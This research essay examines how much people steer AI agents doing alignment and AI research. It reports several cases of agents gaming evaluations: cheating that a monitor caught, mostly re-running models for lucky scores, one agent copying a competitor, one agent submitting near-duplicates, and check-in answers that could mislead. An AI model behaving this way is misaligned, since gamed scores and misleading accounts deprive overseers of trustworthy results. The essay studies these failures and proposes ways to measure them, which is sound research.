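These are only a few cases, and the people who ran them also interpreted them. Some of the evidence comes from "check-ins", where the researchers copy an agent's conversation partway through a run and ask the copy what it is trying to achieve. Another model then rates how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour match what the researchers wanted. An agent could give a misleading answer, and the question could change how it describes its work. The submissions are firmer evidence, since near-identical posts are easy to recognise.

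Human feedback during a project can also work well. Google DeepMind has extended Co-Scientist, its hypothesis-generating system, to plan experiments and operate laboratory equipment. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the system went through 25 rounds of human feedback before it produced a layered material close to the intended one, though nobody has yet confirmed the material's atomic structure. People led this materials project, collaborated with the system on a biology project, and left it to do a computer science project alone. Because the three projects differed in both field and amount of human involvement, we can't tell from them how much the involvement helped.

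### Deciding which results to keep

The method with the highest score on a leaderboard may be no better than many below it, even though it is the easiest one to choose to keep. For two problems, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard, rating the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

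Chen and colleagues audited only four methods per problem and don't treat this as a general result. If it holds elsewhere, a person could choose the simplest or best-understood method from the top half of the leaderboard and lose very little.

People can also look for results that agents got by luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the study's 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had re-run the same model hoping for a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard.

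Checking all 1,601 methods by hand would take too long. At 20 minutes each, it would take about 530 hours, or 13 working weeks. A random sample of 50 would have a 70% chance of including at least one of the 39 cheats, which would show that agents cheat but leave most cases undiscovered. With limited time, a person should probably concentrate on the few methods that someone intends to use.

The short papers that agents wrote in the August study help with this, because a monitor rejects a paper if the code does something materially different from what the paper describes. Without a fixed format, agents' writing can become very hard to follow. In Arcadia's experience, the language always drifts during a run, and one title from late in a run includes the phrase "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0".

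People can judge a run too favorably or too harshly. After one of Arcadia's runs, on teaching a model new concepts, the researcher in charge reported that every agent had stayed focused. Using the check-ins, the team later found that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor and another had submitted more than ten near-duplicates. In the second writing run, the researcher dismissed the whole effort and missed the agent that was collecting real data.

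### How much people steer inside AI companies

Most of what outsiders know about who chooses research problems at AI companies comes from the companies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's staff still choose what to work on and which findings deserve more effort, and they make the final decision on whether to expand, halt or release a system. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November describes AI companies in nearly the same words, so it may not be independent evidence. It adds that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects.

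Company statistics mostly concern tasks that someone has already defined, and success rates on those tasks don't show who decided they were worth doing. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents in OpenAI's November follow-up finished, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

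In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and concluded that people remained involved even where agents had automated parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is the most direct number available on steering, but it doesn't show who set a project's direction. If agents made every code change in a project without help, the figure would be 0% even if a person had chosen the problem and the measure of success. A person could also steer most of the code changes in a project that an agent had proposed.

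Google DeepMind may already rely on agents more than the October figure suggests. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress. The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, so people could still be setting the direction. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that agents control part of the computing used to develop future versions of Gemini. That control is closer to setting direction, because computing time limits which experiments can run, but the agents could be scheduling work according to people's priorities.

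METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and interviewed about 15 people. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times is plausible, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

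Progress could double without agents choosing any directions. Suppose people spend a tenth of a project's time on direction-setting and the rest on work that agents can speed up. The project takes half as long if agents make that remaining work 2.25 times faster:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/2.25) = 2

Human choices would limit progress much more at higher speeds. In this example, the project could never go more than ten times faster, however fast the agents became. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as one of METR's central conclusions that there is no observed bottleneck to further acceleration. But at about twice the earlier speed, a bottleneck in direction-setting might not be visible yet.

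### What human steering can miss

A person who sets the direction may still choose a familiar one. The scientists Bao and colleagues surveyed were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. A researcher who steers agents away from anything unfamiliar could narrow a project as much as a leaderboard can.

People may also take their priorities from the same models that run the agents. If a researcher asks Claude for promising problems and gives one to a team of Claude agents, the project's record will show that a human set the direction, even though Claude suggested the problem. OpenAI's statement that people set its priorities doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't explain how they choose them.

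Arcadia's writing task was about this kind of influence, but it produced little evidence. In both attempts, the agents mainly found what share of the changes to the code of Inspect, a tool for testing models, Claude had made. That share shows that researchers use Claude to write software, but it doesn't show that Claude affects which questions they ask. A better test would be to have researchers rank possible projects, let half of them discuss the list with a model, and then have everyone rank the projects again. If the rankings of those who used the model became more alike, some of the direction that seems to come from humans would be coming from the model.

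### Is human guidance already unnecessary?

For well-measured problems, there is a good case that it is. Besides the August comparison, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

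In that experiment, people still chose the audits that produced the score, set limits on side effects, and allowed the agent to change only the training data. The agent was trying to raise its score on those audits, so 65% may overstate how well aligned the model would be elsewhere.

Others see choosing and measuring problems as the harder part. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. The subtitle of Google DeepMind's essay *Conjecture machines* similarly refers to a "new validation bottleneck in science". The essay also describes an agent as a system that someone gives a goal, so choosing the goal remains the user's job.

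The two views are compatible because they concern different decisions. A team with a reliable score and good published methods to build on may not need advice on where to start. The single-benchmark tests show how much depends on having a reliable score.

But a decision can be difficult without requiring a human. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see AI's growing role in company research as a sign that full automation is coming. Full automation would require agents to choose measures as well as methods. Arcadia's backdoor team did this on one task with a clear purpose, but nobody has compared measures designed by agents with those designed by people.

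Researchers could make that comparison with a well-understood failure such as sycophancy. Experts and agents would each design benchmarks from the same written description. Some teams of agents would then search for methods using the experts' benchmarks, and others using the agents'. The researchers would try all the winning methods on trusted tests that neither group had seen. If the agents' benchmarks led to equally good methods, people could delegate at least some of the work of measuring success. Testing an agent's choice of problem would be much harder, because there is no trusted test of which problems matter most.
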